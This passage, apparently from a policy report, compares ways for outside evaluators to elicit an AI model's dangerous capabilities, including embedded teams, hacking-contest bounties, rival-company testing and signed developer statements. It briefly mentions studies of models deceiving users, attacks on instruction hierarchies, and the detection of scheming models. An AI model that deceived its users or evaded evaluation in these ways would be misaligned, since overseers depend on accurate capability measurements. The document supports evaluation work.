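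But the investigators wanted to know why the agents had misbehaved, not how well the model could hack, and they had no opportunity to run the main model to test its hacking ability. The two visits are good evidence that a company can let outsiders in and that the outsiders will find things, but almost no evidence on whether an embedded team would get a higher score from a model than it would through an API.

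The next visits may not settle this either. Anthropic's chief executive has promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded teams begin by assessing the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and whether models are aligned. They think pre-release tests usually need only an API. They also expect that evaluators will have to move some staff from those tests to embedded work, so more visits could mean fewer capability tests, at least for a while. For the hospital test, a sensible compromise would be to run the tasks through an API and send one or two people into the company to read the elicitation log and question the engineers.

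### Offering a prize

Evaluators could also pay outsiders to raise a model's score. In 2025, Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research proposed elicitation bounties after running AI tracks in two hacking contests. If the prize grows with the score, contestants have an incentive to produce the high score that a self-interested developer would rather not see.

The first contest, in March 2025, had 20 puzzles and a prize pool of $7,500. Petrov and Volkov had chosen puzzles they expected AI to solve about half the time, based on earlier tests of one of their own agents. Four of the seven AI agents that took part each solved 19.

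The results are weaker evidence for crowdsourcing than they seem. Two of the seven agents in the first contest were Palisade's. One of them, Claude Code with a suitable prompt, was among the four that solved 19, so the outside entrants matched Palisade's best agent but didn't beat it. Another of the four came from a team at a leading AI company. In the second, harder contest, three of the four agents were Palisade's. The only outside entrant solved 20 of 62 puzzles, while Palisade's best agent solved five. The prize had brought in a better scaffold, but if that one team had not entered, Palisade would have concluded that AI could solve five puzzles.

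An organiser can't count on the right people turning up. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that use AI for hacking, expecting them to welcome the publicity, and none accepted. The start-up that built the best agent in the second contest had contacted Palisade on its own initiative. The $7,500 prize pool was much less than the elicitation really cost, since the start-up worked for 500 hours and would have earned only $15 an hour if it had won the whole pool.

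In these contests, a developer only had to provide its ordinary product. This limits the developer's influence, but it also makes a bounty best suited to models the public can already use. Few developers would give hundreds of strangers an unreleased or helpful-only model, and nobody should give them tasks about making a pathogen. For the hospital test, an evaluator could publish some harmless development tasks, invite contestants to submit scaffolds, and run the best ones on the hidden tasks itself. That would protect the hidden tasks, and if the developer let the evaluator run the scaffolds with an unreleased model, the contestants would not need access to it.

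### Testing a rival's model

Employees of another AI company already have the skill that many outside evaluators lack. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal tests on the other's models. In *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, OpenAI (2025) reports that it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. All six models were already public. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models, and OpenAI accessed Claude through a public API.

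Both companies studied what a model tends to do, such as deceive its users or comply with a harmful request, rather than what it can do. The exchange therefore shows that two competitors can agree to test each other's models, but not that either could elicit the capabilities of the other's model well.

OpenAI's experience suggests that developers might struggle to test each other's models fairly. It warned that fair comparisons were difficult because each company had "deep familiarity" with its own models. In one test of whether models follow their operator's instructions over a user's, OpenAI's testers had developed the attacks on particular models, then replayed them on others. Claude did very well, which OpenAI said was to be expected because the attacks had targeted OpenAI's own models. A scaffold tuned to a company's own model could mislead in a similar way. It might get the best out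 of GPT and much less out of Claude, so Claude's low score would be falsely reassuring.

The developer under test can also end the arrangement. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over terms of use. Both companies said this was unrelated to the tests. Even so, a test of dangerous capabilities shouldn't depend on two competitors cooperating. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wanted more standard tools, and thought government institutes and similar bodies were well placed to provide them. One of those bodies could also be given the access to the model, with engineers from the rival company advising it.

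### Signing a statement and checking it later

A developer could do its own elicitation and then state formally that it has not missed or hidden anything obvious. In its guidelines, METR (2024) asks whoever did the elicitation to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe their safety margin is large enough to cover later improvements. Another team should then try to beat the score. Later, someone should compare the performance people have gotten from the model with what the first team predicted.

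Nobody appears to have tried the whole procedure, but parts of it have happened separately. OpenAI's unverified assurance to METR about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max resembled the first declaration. Project Naptime worked like the second team's check, though nobody planned it that way. If Meta had declared that there was no easy way to raise the score on its buffer-overflow tests, Google's result would have disproved it.

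It would not have shown that Meta was lying. A dishonest developer can be caught only if its statement is precise enough to be proved false. The developer of the hospital model might declare that it knows of no way for one engineer to raise the score by more than 5 points in two weeks. Suppose the score is 42%, and a second team gets 60% in ten days by letting the model keep a file of notes. If the developer's log shows that its engineers tried this method a month before signing, the statement was false. If the method first appeared in a paper published after the test, the developer was merely unlucky, although the model is just as dangerous.

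The second team needs the same version of the model, with the same fine-tuning access. It also needs the first team's full log, or it will waste its two weeks repeating the first team's failures. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that companies publish enough detail for others to run the same tests and compare scores. A summary would be enough for the public.

The less often a regulator checks developers' statements, the larger the penalty for a false one has to be. Suppose it checks one statement in four, and a check exposes a withheld method half the time. A developer that withholds a method then has a 12.5% chance of being caught. If avoiding the safeguards is worth $100 million to the developer, the penalty has to exceed $800 million to make lying unprofitable. If the regulator checked every statement, the threshold would fall to $200 million. Most companies probably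 care about their reputations too, which lowers these figures, but a statement that nobody will check provides little more assurance than the developer's word.

Comparing a team's predictions with later results would show whether its margins are too small. If the team predicts that nobody will get its models above 50% within a year, and people reach 45%, 58% and 70% with the next three, regulators could widen the margins. They would learn this only after the models had been in use for months, so the comparison would improve later tests more than it would protect the public from models already in use.

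### Trade secrets

Developers object that outsiders who see enough to test a model well will also see enough to copy it. This risk is real at deeper levels of access. For example, researchers have worked out details of a model's size and structure from the probabilities it gives to words. Charnock and colleagues propose keeping the weights on the developer's servers, having evaluators work through a controlled interface, and recording what they do. Confidentiality agreements and expiring accounts would add some protection.

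Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that an evaluator has to protect its held-out tests from the developer, just as the developer has to protect its model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), who studied the security of remote evaluations, also look for safeguards that cover both sides. Working on the developer's premises protects the model better than working remotely, because company laptops and supervised rooms make it harder to take anything away. But it doesn't protect the evaluator's hidden tasks, which would be on the developer's equipment.

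Some of a developer's confidential knowledge can leave the company only in an evaluator's memory. A METR employee who learns a good elicitation method at Anthropic could use it a month later on OpenAI's model. The public would gain a more accurate score, but OpenAI might recognise the method in the transcripts and adopt it in its products. Cooling-off periods wouldn't prevent this, since the employee hasn't changed jobs. METR could assign separate people to each company, but then it would lose much of the benefit of working with several. For its own speciality, detecting models that scheme, Apollo Research instead thinks evaluators should pool what they learn across developers, because this skill doesn't give any company a commercial edge.

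Elicitation is hard to separate from product development, since a scaffold that helps a model break into a network probably also helps it write software. But most of the methods that raised scores in the published experiments weren't secret. A developer with a valuable method could run it for the evaluator. Apollo Research also suggests that a third party could inspect sensitive material and report only its conclusion. In the hospital test, that conclusion could be as short as "the developer used its best known scaffold".

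### Dangerous knowledge

A helpful-only model could be stolen, and a dishonest evaluator could also use it to plan a real attack. Developers can reasonably require background checks and limit each person's access to what the job requires. They can also keep the most dangerous transcripts on their own premises.

The people who elicit the model don't always have to see the dangerous questions. A team could develop its prompts and scaffold on laboratory problems with harmless organisms, and a government body could then run the finished set-up on the dangerous questions. If harmless and dangerous work require the same skills, the score will be only slightly lower than if the team had worked on the dangerous questions directly. If they don't, the government's testers will have to do some elicitation themselves, and they will need the developer's advice more than anyone else.

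### Short deadlines

Twenty business days is four weeks, nearly half the time between releases for a company that brings out a model every two months. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that waiting could delay a release, and that the developer may change the model so much in those weeks that the evaluators test the wrong version.

Evaluators could start earlier, on a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). They would use the first three weeks to build a scaffold and fix its faults, then spend the last week running the graded tasks on the final version. AISI has suggested spreading out tests in this way, with one round when a model in training outperforms the best earlier model and more after release if the developer adds tools or outsiders invent a better scaffold. Tests after release come too late to prevent a first misuse, but the developer can still add safeguards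 or withdraw the model unless it has published the weights.

A company that can't give evaluators more time might offer deeper access instead. Evaluators who can see the model's probabilities need fewer attempts, and good documentation saves them from rediscovering how the model works. But access only partly makes up for a short evaluation. A team with one week can't read a thousand pages of test reports, and reading can't replace a fine-tuning experiment that takes ten days.

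### Adopting the developer's outlook

In its report on the OpenAI incident, METR acknowledged that it needs developers' cooperation and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. Few evaluators have admitted this, but METR is probably not the only one affected.

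Working closely with a developer can also narrow what evaluators think to try. An engineer who sincerely but wrongly believes that longer time limits don't help the hospital model may persuade them not to test longer limits. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors face a similar problem because they also keep inspectors on site for long periods. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between visits and having colleagues who were not embedded review the findings. The drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems.

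Evaluators could also measure the value of the developer's advice by first spending two weeks eliciting the model without it, recording the score, and only then asking the developer's engineers what they would do differently. If the score then rose from 30% to 45%, the advice might have been worth up to 15 points. To separate the effect of the advice from that of the extra time, a second team of similar skill could carry on for the same period without it. If that team reached 36%, the advice would account for about 9 of the 15 points. This would supply the missing measurement of developers' private knowledge, and evaluators could make it during a real test. It would take roughly twice the labour, so they might do it for only one or two models a year.

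### The designs side by side

The developer still sets the threshold in all of these arrangements. "The developer" in the table's third column describes present practice, and a regulator could set the threshold instead without changing the rest of the design.

| Design | Who writes the tasks | Who sets the threshold | Who elicits | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing through an interface | Usually the evaluator | The developer | The evaluator | Little time, and no easy way to notice withheld advice |
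| Embedded evaluators | The evaluator, the developer or both | The developer | The evaluator, with help from the developer's staff | Evaluators may adopt the company's outlook, and nobody has tried it on a capability test |
| Open bounty | The organiser | Nobody in Palisade's contests | Anyone who enters | The best people may not enter, and secret models and dangerous tasks are mostly off limits |
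| Rival developer | The rival | Nobody in the 2025 exchange | The rival | Commercial motives, and less familiarity with the model |
| Signed statement with later checks | The developer or an outsider | The developer | The developer, then a second team | The second team may find the danger only after release |
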